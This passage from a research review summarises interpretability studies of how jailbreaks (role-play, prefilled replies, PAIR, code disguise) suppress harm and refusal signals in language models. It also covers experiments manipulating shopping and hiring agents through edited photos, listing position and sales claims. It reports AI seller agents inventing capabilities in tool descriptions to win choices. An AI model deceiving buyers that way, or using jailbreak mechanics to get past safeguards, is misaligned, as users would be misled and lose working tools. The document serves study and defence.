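The directions from the two positions were almost unrelated. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet steering along either made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, the researchers asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, strengthening the harm signal changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal left it at "No". For harmful requests, weakening the harm signal changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

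This is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgement of harm, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not, because "No" is also a natural word of refusal. Strengthening the refusal direction produced "No" for harmful requests too. When a reader of their forum post questioned whether "No" counted as a refusal, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may simply produce refusal words, not a decision to decline. Repeating the test with neutral answers, such as A and B, would help settle this.

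When jailbreaks used added strings of text, persuasion or prompt templates, the refusal signal fell overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some of them. A detector based only on Qwen2's harm signal correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Training the models to accept harmful requests also left the harm signal mostly unchanged.

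Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the signal from the request to the start of the answer. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, grammatical form and requested output, which makes it less likely that their harm signal only tracked the subject. They calculated d, the difference between the model's average states for the two kinds of request, with and without a role-play scenario around them. The share of the signal that survived the role-play is

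retention = (d with role-play · d without) / (d without · d without).

A retention of 1 means the signal is as strong as before, and 0 means it is gone. In successful jailbreaks, retention was high at the request but much lower where the answer begins. It fell further there when the role-play overcame a refusal than when the model still refused. Reversing some of the internal changes at that point restored refusals, so those changes helped cause the jailbreaks.

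Part of the high retention is automatic. These models process each token using only the text up to that point, so instructions that follow the request cannot change the signal within the request. But the persona and part of the scenario came before the request and could have changed the signal. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that a part of the role-play that had little effect alone could have a much larger effect when combined with the others. A simple counterfactual pair, which adds one feature at a time to a plain request, would miss such combinations.

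In another type of attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that this reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of 100 harmful prompts from 100% to 3%. A classifier trained to detect harm from the model's internal state scored the prompts the model now answered at 0.975 on average, compared with 0.966 for harmful prompts refused without the attack and 0.055 for harmless ones. But the classifier's harmful training prompts all came from one collection, AdvBench, and it scored unsafe prompts with different phrasing at only 0.49 on average. It may therefore have detected AdvBench's style as well as harm.

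### Attacks that weaken the harm signal

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found that the harm signal usually falls when a jailbreak works. The researchers studied seven models with 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts, focusing on four that are fairly easy to jailbreak: two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They calculated the harm direction by comparing harmful questions with harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording. Successful jailbreaks lowered the signal at the end of the prompt in most of the models, though much less in MPT.

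The size of the drop in the signal did not predict how well an attack worked. A poem-based attack caused one of the largest drops but succeeded on only 33% of prompts with Vicuna 13B. An attack that gave Qwen1.5 an evil persona lowered the signal much less but succeeded 96% of the time. But Ball and colleagues measured the drops only in successful attempts. Comparing successes and failures of the same attack would better test whether a larger drop makes success more likely.

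In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that what happens inside the model depends on the attack. They calculated harm and refusal directions for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested three attacks. They also took measurements over the first 32 tokens of the response, to see whether a signal missing from the prompt would appear later. The table shows the results for Llama, and Qwen's were similar.

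| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Rewriting the request repeatedly (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| Hiding the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker, but above those for harmless answers |

The persona attack matches Zhao and colleagues' account, and the code attack comes closest to a request that the model does not register as harmful. PAIR is puzzling because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. The strength of that signal alone therefore does not determine what the model will do, and it would be too simple to read the signal as a decision to refuse.

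The strong signals during the answer suggest that the model registers harmful text as it writes it, but they could partly reflect what the answer is about. Chua and colleagues took their harmful examples from AdvBench and their harmless ones from ordinary conversations, so the two sets differ in subject and style as well as harm. Comparing a harmful answer with a safe one on the same subject, such as advice on preventing the same crime, would help separate the effects of harm and subject.

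Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate both signals together on harmful text, which should defeat jailbreaks that work by suppressing only one of them. The training reduced PAIR's success rate on Llama from 47.0% to 6.0%, but the code attack's rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%, as we would expect if that attack left little signal to work with. However, ordinary refusal training on the same data cut PAIR's success rate to 4.7%, so the result is not strong evidence for the explanation. The clearer benefit of linking the signals was fewer needless refusals. On one test, the linked model refused 3.5% of harmless questions, compared with 23.9% after ordinary refusal training.

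### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the harm signal was measured. Suppose it averages 0 for harmless requests and 10 for harmful ones, and a jailbreak lowers it from 10 to 6. Ball and colleagues would correctly record a large drop, while Zhao and colleagues, who asked which group a request was closer to, would also be correct to count it as harmful.

Results also depend on which attacks and models researchers test. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) describes a 2023 result by Zou and colleagues, in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues point out that this result came from one model and two types of jailbreak. A study of mostly persona attacks would probably find that the model still represents the requests as harmful,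 while a study of mostly coded requests would probably find that it doesn't.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of attack. They used sparse autoencoders to look for internal features that affected refusal. They labelled those that appeared in all seven categories of harm they studied as refusal features, and those specific to some categories as harm features. Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for much larger sets of random features. This supports the idea that signs of harm activate refusal.

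The researchers then took harmful requests disguised as innocent ones and had GPT-4o rewrite them plainly. For requests that the model refused in plain form, the table shows how much weaker the features were in the disguised version.

| Model | Refusal features, jailbreak succeeded | Refusal features, jailbreak failed | Harm features, jailbreak succeeded | Harm features, jailbreak failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
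| Gemma 2 2B | 73% | 18% | 49% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

In both Gemma and Llama, refusal features fell about four times as much when a jailbreak succeeded as when it failed. The same type of disguise substantially lowered harm features in Gemma but barely changed them in Llama.

A feature that represents harm in general would appear in every category, so Yeo and colleagues would have labelled it as refusal. Some of the drop in "refusal" features could then be a drop in recognised harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more across categories than refusal directions do, which makes this less worrying but does not rule it out.

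### Whether different attacks share a cause

If all jailbreaks worked in the same way, researchers could learn about new attacks by studying old ones. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether they do, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 methods. They trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal state, before it wrote anything, whether an attempt would succeed. When the training data included every method, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

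The researchers then trained the classifier without one of the ten most successful methods and tested it on that method. Average accuracy for the simplest type of classifier fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models, but was 79% on Ministral 8B, which had no special safety training. Features that predict whether known attacks succeed therefore often fail to predict whether a new one will.

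Different attacks may still share a cause. Some methods worked much more often than others, so a classifier could score well just by identifying the method. If one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, identifying the method is enough to predict the outcome 90% of the time. This would not help with an unfamiliar method, even if that method worked through the same internal changes.

Steering showed that the classifiers had found features that affect whether a model complies, not just features that identify the attacks. Kirch and colleagues shifted the models' internal states towards or away from what a classifier associated with jailbreak success, then gave them 100 plain harmful requests. Average compliance was 21.0% without steering. With a classifier that could represent curved boundaries between success and failure, compliance rose to 41.0% when they steered towards success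 and fell to 4.8% when they steered away. With a linear classifier, it rose only to 27.8% and fell only to 15.2%. The single direction that a linear classifier finds may therefore miss part of what makes jailbreaks succeed.

Ball and colleagues' steering results seem to support a common cause more. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the internal change it caused, then subtracted that average from the model's state during other successful jailbreaks. They repeated the test after removing the harm direction from the average. To control for the disruption that any steering causes, they subtracted a random direction of the same size. The table shows how many jailbreaks still worked.

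| Model | After subtracting a random direction | After subtracting the jailbreak's change | After subtracting the change without its harm part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |

In the first three models, removing the harm direction made the correction much less effective, so restoring the harm signal must account for a large part of its success. Removing the direction made little difference in MPT, which fits the small drop in the harm signal that Ball and colleagues had measured there. The steering also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points, so damage to the model may explain some of Qwen's result.

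Ball and colleagues' results are compatible with Kirch and colleagues', because an intervention that works on many attacks does not prove that the attacks share a cause. Pushing a model back towards the internal state it has when it receives a plain harmful request might restore refusal however the attack worked.

Kumar and Ahuja instead look for the cause of one jailbreak at a time. Their method, LOCA, starts from a successful jailbreak and a plain version of the request that the model refuses. It estimates which single feature, if copied from the plain version at one token, would bring the model's next-word prediction closest to the refusal. It makes that change, recalculates, and repeats until the model refuses. In Llama this took six changes on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20. In early layers the most important changes were in the user's request, but in later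 layers they were almost all in punctuation and the markers after the request. This is consistent with information about harm moving from the request to the place where the answer begins.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a simpler attempt to undo four successful attacks by deleting the three features that each attack had strengthened most. None of the deletions restored a refusal. The study attributes this to attacks spreading their effects over many features. Alternatively, the attacks may have worked mainly by suppressing features, which deleting other features would not restore. LOCA can restore what an attack suppressed, and it chooses features by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by how much they changed.

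### Jailbreaks that work on several models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, examined when a jailbreak for one model also works on another. They tested 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests gave 10,329 inputs, and each model answered each input ten times. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it supplied what the harmful request asked for. The researchers used the average of the ten scores to measure the jailbreak's strength, and the highest score to determine whether it had succeeded at least once.

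To compare how two models represent text, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others closest to it inside each model. Similarity was the number of prompts on both models' lists divided by the number on either. If the two lists for every prompt shared 50 entries, the similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33. Because the prompts were harmless, this measure did not depend directly on which requests the models refuse.

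Stronger jailbreaks were more likely to transfer, and a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. Among the 380 pairs (counting each direction separately), no highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related when both models had at least 14 billion parameters. The relationship may look slightly stronger than it is, because the researchers measured similarity at the depth in the network that best predicted transfer. Li and colleagues' jailbreaks from synthetic conversations fit the pattern, since they seldom worked outside the Llama family.

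Similar models might share jailbreaks only because they had similar safety training. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. They also trained the imitator on its own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. In one of the three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong against the imitator worked more often on the imitated model after this training, even though the training included none of that model's answers to harmful requests.

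Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not only safety training's failure to cover unusual requests. The experiment is evidence that similarity between models helps jailbreaks transfer, but training one model to imitate another also changes its style and its readiness to follow instructions. A stronger test would train the same model to imitate a third one. If similarity is responsible, its jailbreaks should transfer better to the third model than to the original target.

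Shared failures make it less likely that a jailbreak reveals something particular to one developer's safety training, such as an unusually low priority on preventing harm. They do not show that the models share values, because models with different values can fail in the same way. A more likely explanation is that safety training in many models attached refusal to representations the models already shared, and left similar gaps. Zhao and colleagues ask a related question, whether safety training teaches models about harm or mainly when to refuse.

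### What compliance implies about values

When a jailbreak suppresses the harm signal, the model's compliance reveals little about its values. Similarly, someone who hands a suitcase to a thief posing as its owner may still care a great deal about theft. The model fails to recognise the harm, which could be as dangerous to users as indifference, but the failure is more like KataGo's miscounting of loops.

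A successful jailbreak reveals more about a model's preferences when the model's internal harm signal remains. A preference for avoiding harm should survive a role-play that doesn't change the harm an answer would do, so compliance in this case is evidence that harm does not reliably guide the model's choices. The remaining signal is not evidence that the model values safety either, because a model can detect harm without preferring to avoid it. In Zhao and colleagues' retrained models, the signal remained even for requests that the models had learned to accept.

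However, the model might still give some weight to harm. Ball and colleagues suggest that when a jailbreak leaves much of the harm signal intact, the signal may fail to trigger a refusal, or following instructions may take priority over it. Researchers could compare these explanations by keeping the role-play the same and varying how serious the harm would be. Refusals should return as the harm gets worse if the model weighs harm against following instructions, but seriousness should make little difference if the signal no longer reaches the answer. The test needs requests whose seriousness the model can distinguish, which researchers could check by asking it to rank them.

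A successful jailbreak is much stronger evidence that a model doesn't value safety if it took one small, natural change of wording than if it took thousands of optimized attempts. To illustrate with invented numbers, start from a 50% chance that a model values safety, and suppose a long search would find a working jailbreak for 90% of models that value safety and 99% of those that don't. A successful search should then lower the 50% estimate only to about 48%. If one ordinary rewording would work on 10% of the models that value safety and 60% of those that don't, its success should lower the same 50% estimate to about 14%.

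## Searches against shopping and hiring agents

A program that shops or screens job applicants picks from many options, whereas a chat model that receives a harmful request either answers or refuses. Sellers and applicants control much of what the program sees, and they have good reason to search for whatever gets their product or application chosen. Researchers can run the same searches to learn what these programs prefer.

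A similar method works on people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an adversary to steer volunteers in three simple tasks. In one, volunteers repeatedly chose between two squares for a chance to earn a smiley face. To steer them towards a target square, the adversary decided before each choice which squares would give a reward, but it had to assign each square exactly 25 rewards in total. It learned its strategy on a neural network that imitated 484 earlier players, because practising on live volunteers would have taken too long. It then got 157 new volunteers to pick the target square 70% of the time, although the equal rewards gave them no overall reason to favour either. It did this mainly by assigning the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to pick that square.

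Each adversary exploited the way a particular kind of learner learns, and was less effective against the other kind. The adversary trained on human data led the imitation of human players to pick the target 76% of the time, but a standard learning algorithm only 55% of the time. The adversary trained on that algorithm succeeded 73% of the time against it and 58% against the imitation of human players.

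### Photographs edited to win a sale

Cherep and colleagues ran their photograph search on four tasks: buying a product, choosing a house, booking a hotel and hiring a job candidate. They used 100 pictures for each task, and the job candidates' pictures were computer-generated. They first reprocessed every original with Nano Banana, Google's image editor, so that the edited pictures could not be chosen just because a machine had processed them.

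The researchers relied on instructions telling the editor to keep the product, building, room or person the same. To check the results, they showed people ten originals and ten edited versions at a time and asked them to match each edited version to its original. Two people judged each of the 400 pairs, and both were wrong on only 11 of them, ten of which showed job candidates.

The researchers tried three search methods. The one that did best overall repeatedly compares two versions of a picture, stopping when they win about equally often or after 30 rounds. Gemini 3 Flash compares them in both orders under three instructions, such as acting as a travel agent or helping a traveller choose. The method uses Gemini's comments to make several new versions of the losing picture, and the best of these becomes the next challenger.

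Nine models then chose between pictures of different items, such as an edited photograph of one lamp and an unedited photograph of another. The table shows how often some of them chose each kind of picture. The simple edit came from a single instruction to make the picture more appealing. If editing made no difference, every figure would be about 50%.

| Who chose | Original | Simple edit | After the search |
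|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 22.4% | 57.1% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.5% | 53.2% | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.4% | 53.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.6% | 56.8% | 67.3% |
| Human volunteers | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% |

Across all tasks and methods, the simple edit raised the choice rate by 20 to 40 percentage points. The two better search methods often added another 10 to 30 points. A seller could therefore get most of the benefit without running a search.

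The human figures come from 64 of the study's 154 volunteers. The others compared the search methods or tested a remedy. People shifted in the same direction as the models and about as far, although the extra gain from this search method narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The edits therefore did not expose a quirk of machine vision, as the invisible patterns that fool image classifiers do. The models may have learned human tastes, or people and models may both have responded to real differences between the items shown.

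### Which edits change the item itself

Cherep and colleagues had a model describe the differences between each original and its final version to find out what the search had changed, then grouped the descriptions into themes. Hotels gained plants, luxury furniture, warm lighting and well-dressed guests. Houses appeared at twilight with better landscaping. Products moved from plain backgrounds into furnished rooms, often with someone using them. Job candidates now wore suits, smiled and appeared in offices.

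The researchers then gave the image editor the themes as instructions for editing 20 new pictures per task. The themed pictures beat the simple edits in every task except the one with products, perhaps because a theme that suits a bed does not suit a backpack. When the researchers used separate themes for each product category, models chose the themed pictures 59.2% of the time and the simple edits 55.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1).

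This is good evidence that the themes as a group carry over to new pictures. But each test applied all of a task's themes together, so it cannot show whether the plants, the lighting or the armchairs caused the effect. Unlike the simple instruction, the themed instructions also told the editor to avoid small adjustments, so bolder editing may explain some of the advantage. Establishing Level 2 (a nameable feature causes the effect) would require pairs of pictures that differ in a single theme.

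Several themes also change what the buyer would get. The searches added pools, patios and outdoor kitchens to houses, and removed power lines. A pool is a legitimate reason to prefer a house, both for a buyer and for a program choosing on the buyer's behalf. If the pool does not exist, the photograph gives the program false information about the house. A twilight photograph, by contrast, changes only how the house is presented. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some of the added amenities would rationally make an item more attractive, and that it is difficult to measure by how much. The matching test cannot resolve this either, since people can easily recognise a house that has gained a pool.

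In the hiring task, few of the edits relate to ability. A suit might show that a candidate knows how to dress for an interview, but an image editor can add one to any photograph. One search method replaced traditional and military clothing with business dress, so a screening program that scores the edited photographs higher could penalise applicants for how their community dresses. But the models were given only photographs, and the effect might be much smaller if they also had the candidates' qualifications.

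Gemini 3 Flash was the only judge during the searches, so the other eight models provide a test of whether they share its preferences. Gemini 3 Flash's choice rate rose by 19 points between the simple edit and the end of the competitive search. The other eight models' rates rose by 14 points on average, so most of the gain carried over. Among those eight, the closely related Gemini 3 Pro had the largest rise, at 17 points.

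But a search with one judge cannot find features that only other models like. If Claude models preferred plain backgrounds and Gemini 3 Flash did not, the search would have discarded every picture with a plain background. One comparison suggests that such differences exist. When the final pictures from different search methods competed directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured those from a rival method, while all seven models from other companies favoured those from the competitive search. Repeating the search with a Claude judge would show which themes depend on the judge.

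Cherep and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a model evens out irrelevant visual details in both pictures before anyone chooses. Three rounds worked better than one but did not remove the effect. Human volunteers, for example, chose the original hotel picture 28% of the time without the remedy and 43% with it. The remedy worked partly by adding the optimized picture's features to the original. That makes the comparison fairer, but the program could end up choosing between pictures that no longer look like the real hotels.

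### A mock shop with random listings

A search tests only the features that the searcher thinks of. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, instead varied a fixed list of features at random and estimated how much each one mattered. Their simulated shop, ACES, shows eight products in two rows of four. An AI agent looks at the page and buys one for a typical person with no stated requirements. For each of eight types of product, the researchers created 500 versions of the page with random positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then fitted a formula called a conditional logit:

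U = position + badges + b₁ ln(price) + b₂ (rating) + b₃ ln(number of reviews) + product

P(a product wins) = e^U / (sum of e^U over all eight products)

The last term in U is a constant for each product that covers anything the experiment did not vary, such as the brand. With only two products, the second line is the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the features varied at random, the fitted weights measure how each feature affects the choice, not just which features popular products tend to have.

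The weights for position were large. The table shows their effect on eight identical products, each of which would win 12.5% of the time if position made no difference.

| Model | Top row, left to right | Bottom row, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11%, 27%, 23%, 15% | 3%, 8%, 7%, 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37%, 12%, 12%, 12% | 13%, 4%, 4%, 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13%, 8%, 20%, 17% | 9%, 6%, 14%, 12% |

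All three agents favoured the top row, but each favoured a different column. Position still mattered when they received the products as a plain text list, so the effect was not limited to screenshots.

These preferences can change without warning. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version. Being in the top row lowered a product's odds of being chosen by about 7% with the preview, but raised them by about 80% with the finished version. The most popular office lamp and toilet paper also changed, and one fitness watch's share of sales fell by 25 percentage points, although the products were the same. A measured preference may therefore apply only to one version of a model.

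The weights also give exchange rates between features, as level 4 requires. A feature that adds u units of utility offsets a price increase by a factor of e^(u/|b₁|). For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top row adds 1.224 units and b₁ is −1.623, which gives a factor of 2.13. A seller who made that move could charge 113% more without losing sales. The figure is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop offsets a price increase of 92% for Claude Sonnet 4, 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a "Sponsored" label makes all three models less likely to buy. The largest figures rest on little data, because the experiment's random changes doubled a product's price only about 1% of the time.

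Allouah and colleagues then told the agents to ignore position. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row still offset an 80% higher price, and having the badge offset a 48% higher price. When they added that the user was price-sensitive, these figures fell to 11% and zero. The badge may therefore be a default that the model uses when it has little information about the user. The preference for the top row is harder to justify, since it partly persisted after the model was told to ignore position.

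### The price of a sales claim

Studies of persuasion often report the rate at which a model chooses a product because of a claim. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, point out that this measure stops working for strong claims, because once a model chooses the product almost every time, a stronger claim cannot raise the rate further. They instead raise the product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. The price difference at that point, called the claim's price equivalent, measures the claim's strength.

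Suppose two equally good pairs of headphones both cost $130, and one carries the line "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." At equal prices, the model always picks that pair. The researchers raise its price in steps while the other stays at $130. In this invented example, the model still picks it 55% of the time at $145.60 (12% more) but only 25% of the time at $153.40 (18% more). Reaching 50% takes 5 points of that 30-point drop, or a sixth, and a sixth of the way between the two prices is $146.90. The claim is therefore worth $16.90, or 13% of the original price. The researchers' actual estimate for GPT-4o was 12.9%.

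A neutral factual sentence also won about 100% of the time at equal prices, but its price equivalent was only 2%, or $2.60 on the same headphones. The two measures can rank claims in opposite orders. GPT-4o chose a product with "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time at equal prices, but stopped choosing it once it cost 1.6% more. It chose "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" only 72% of the time at equal prices, yet that wording could offset a 22.3% higher price. This could be because the stock claim has a mild effect on nearly every choice, while the "9 out of 10" wording has a strong effect on fewer choices.

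The table gives price equivalents for headphones as a percentage of the price. The last column shows how often each model chose the more expensive of two identical products when their prices differed by 10%.

| Model | Best-seller claim | Recommended by experts | Few left in stock | 9 out of 10 keep it | Chose the dearer identical product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 22.3 | 1% |
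| GPT-4o mini | 10.4 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 7.6 | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8 | 4.0 | 0 | 9.3 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Nova Micro | over 110 | 1.9 | 1.2 | over 110 | 44% |

Price equivalents are hard to compare across models because they depend on each model's sensitivity to price as well as the claim's effect. Nova Micro hardly responds to price, so even a modest claim can appear to be worth more than the product. Claude Sonnet's figure for experts is low because it responds strongly to price. At equal prices, all six models chose the recommended product between 75% and 100% of the time, but Claude Sonnet quickly switched when that product's price rose.

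A high price equivalent does not prove that a model's choices are irrational. A product with 10,000 buyers may well be better than one with no such information. GPT-4o also seemed to give more weight to relevant recommendations. On a coffee machine, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 1.9%, while a recommendation from suitable experts was worth 21.6%. The line about buyers keeping the product is better evidence of a bias, because both versions state the same fact. But GPT-4o did not respond to other changes of form, such as writing a percentage as a fraction.

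Buecheler and colleagues show each product first in half of the trials. As with judge models, though, a strong habit of picking one position can still push the rate at which an agent chooses each product towards half, which looks like indifference between the products. The results also depend on wording, as twelve truthful rewrites of one product description gave price equivalents between 2.3% and 8.0%. The researchers therefore trust the rankings and rough sizes more than the exact percentages.

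The exchange rate also depends on what the other options are. Allouah and colleagues' random trials imply that a 1% price cut raises the odds of Claude Sonnet 4 picking a product by about 1.6%. At that rate, if one of eight identical products were 1% cheaper, the model would pick it about 12.7% of the time, barely more than an equal share of 12.5%. When the researchers ran this test, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the cheaper product 99.5% of the time. Price seems to decide the choice when products are otherwise identical, but to be only one of several factors when they vary.

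This helps explain why a badge could be worth 92% of the price to one Claude model while sales claims were worth only a few percent to another. Buecheler and colleagues used closely matched products, whereas the random trials used products that differed in many ways. A level 4 claim should therefore specify the kind of choice in which researchers measured the exchange rate.

### Choosing by the name of the source

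A familiar name can influence a model much as a sales claim can. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on pairs of texts with the same content but different sources. In one test, the models chose which of two news stories met higher journalistic standards. Many of the larger models consistently favoured certain outlets, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same ones.

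These preferences often made sense in context. When the researchers labelled papers with journal names, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health research but only 19% of the time for computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This looks more like a judgement about expertise than a general preference for famous names.

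Other results depended on details that should not matter. Models responded differently when given a source's age in years than when given its founding date, though both give the same information. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its social media handle, which it may not have recognised. If models rely on how a name looks, an impostor with a similar name could benefit from the same preference.

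A model's stated preferences did not reliably predict its choices. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between stories.

Khan and colleagues also used three real articles on each of 3,855 news events, one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models tended to choose stories from the left and centre. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted, and models chose stories from right-leaning outlets more often under the names of other outlets. Without the swap, researchers could mistake a preference for certain outlets for a preference for certain political views.

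Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. Positive instructions worked better. In a separate test with real Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. In the mock shop, agents likewise largely failed to ignore position when told to, but readily gave more weight to price. Users may therefore get better results by telling an agent what to look for than what to disregard.

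### Sellers that write for AI buyers

Companies can also use AI to make their listings more attractive to these buyers. Allouah and colleagues tested a single rewrite. They gave GPT-4.1 a picture of the shop page, one product's features, and sales figures for all eight products, and asked it to improve that product's title without inventing anything. They compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it, using the same page arrangements.

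The new titles raised the product's share of sales by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The gain was statistically significant in only a quarter of the 24 combinations of product type and buyer, but some of those gains were large. One title for a leather desk pad moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front and added the word "large". The pad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, but by only 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The title changed in several ways at once, so it is unclear which change raised the pad's share with GPT-4.1.

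Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, let sellers keep rewriting. The sellers offered real online tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram, with ten tools competing on each platform. Before the experiment, the researchers ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 kinds of information it returned, so they knew which tools could answer each of 360 questions.

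The buyers were two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They received one question at a time and chose a tool based only on the tools' descriptions. Each tool had an AI seller that wrote its description and could see a sample of the tool's real output, the other descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. The seller's one-sentence instruction was to get its tool chosen more often in the next round, and it did not mention rivals or honesty. The sellers had 19 chances to rewrite, so they were in effect searching for descriptions that the buyers would choose more often.

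All five models tested as sellers began to claim that their tools provided information the tools usually failed to return. On Amazon, the original descriptions contained an average of 0.4 such claims. By the end, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 for four of the models and 5.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sellers using Gemini 3.8 Flash also copied the most popular descriptions until the tools sounded nearly identical.

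With the other four models, buyers did about as well as before, and often slightly better, because longer lists of features helped them identify the useful tools. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of questions that the chosen tool could answer fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where a random choice would score 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. Tools that could answer almost none of the questions received between a quarter and two fifths of the choices.

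The buyers probably still preferred useful tools, but the descriptions they had used to judge usefulness had become worthless as evidence. They then chose the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of questions, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. The order was random, so this position effect, which might be harmless between similar products, left buyers with tools that could not do the job.

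The sellers' behaviour is also evidence about the models behind them. All five had the same instruction and incentive, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash made at least seven times as many claims unsupported by its own sample output as any other model. But when Tang and colleagues added one sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tools return, Gemini exaggerated only mildly. This suggests that Gemini has a weak default towards honesty more than a strong preference for deceiving buyers. The other models were not fully honest either, since none removed the claims in the original descriptions that their sample output contradicted.

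## Preferences measured directly, and inputs optimized to be liked

Experiments with shops and job applications each measure a few preferences in one kind of choice. To claim that a model values something, researchers also need measurements made without an attack. They can ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, without a sales pitch for either, and repeat this until they have ranked hundreds of outcomes. They can also use the model's answers to guide a search for inputs it prefers. Such searches have produced texts that models choose over saving a human life.

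### Ranking states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question several times and in both orders to get a choice probability for each pair.

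To turn the choices into utilities, they used a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula called a Thurstonian model. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model should pick the better outcome 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 0.5, it should do so 92% of the time.

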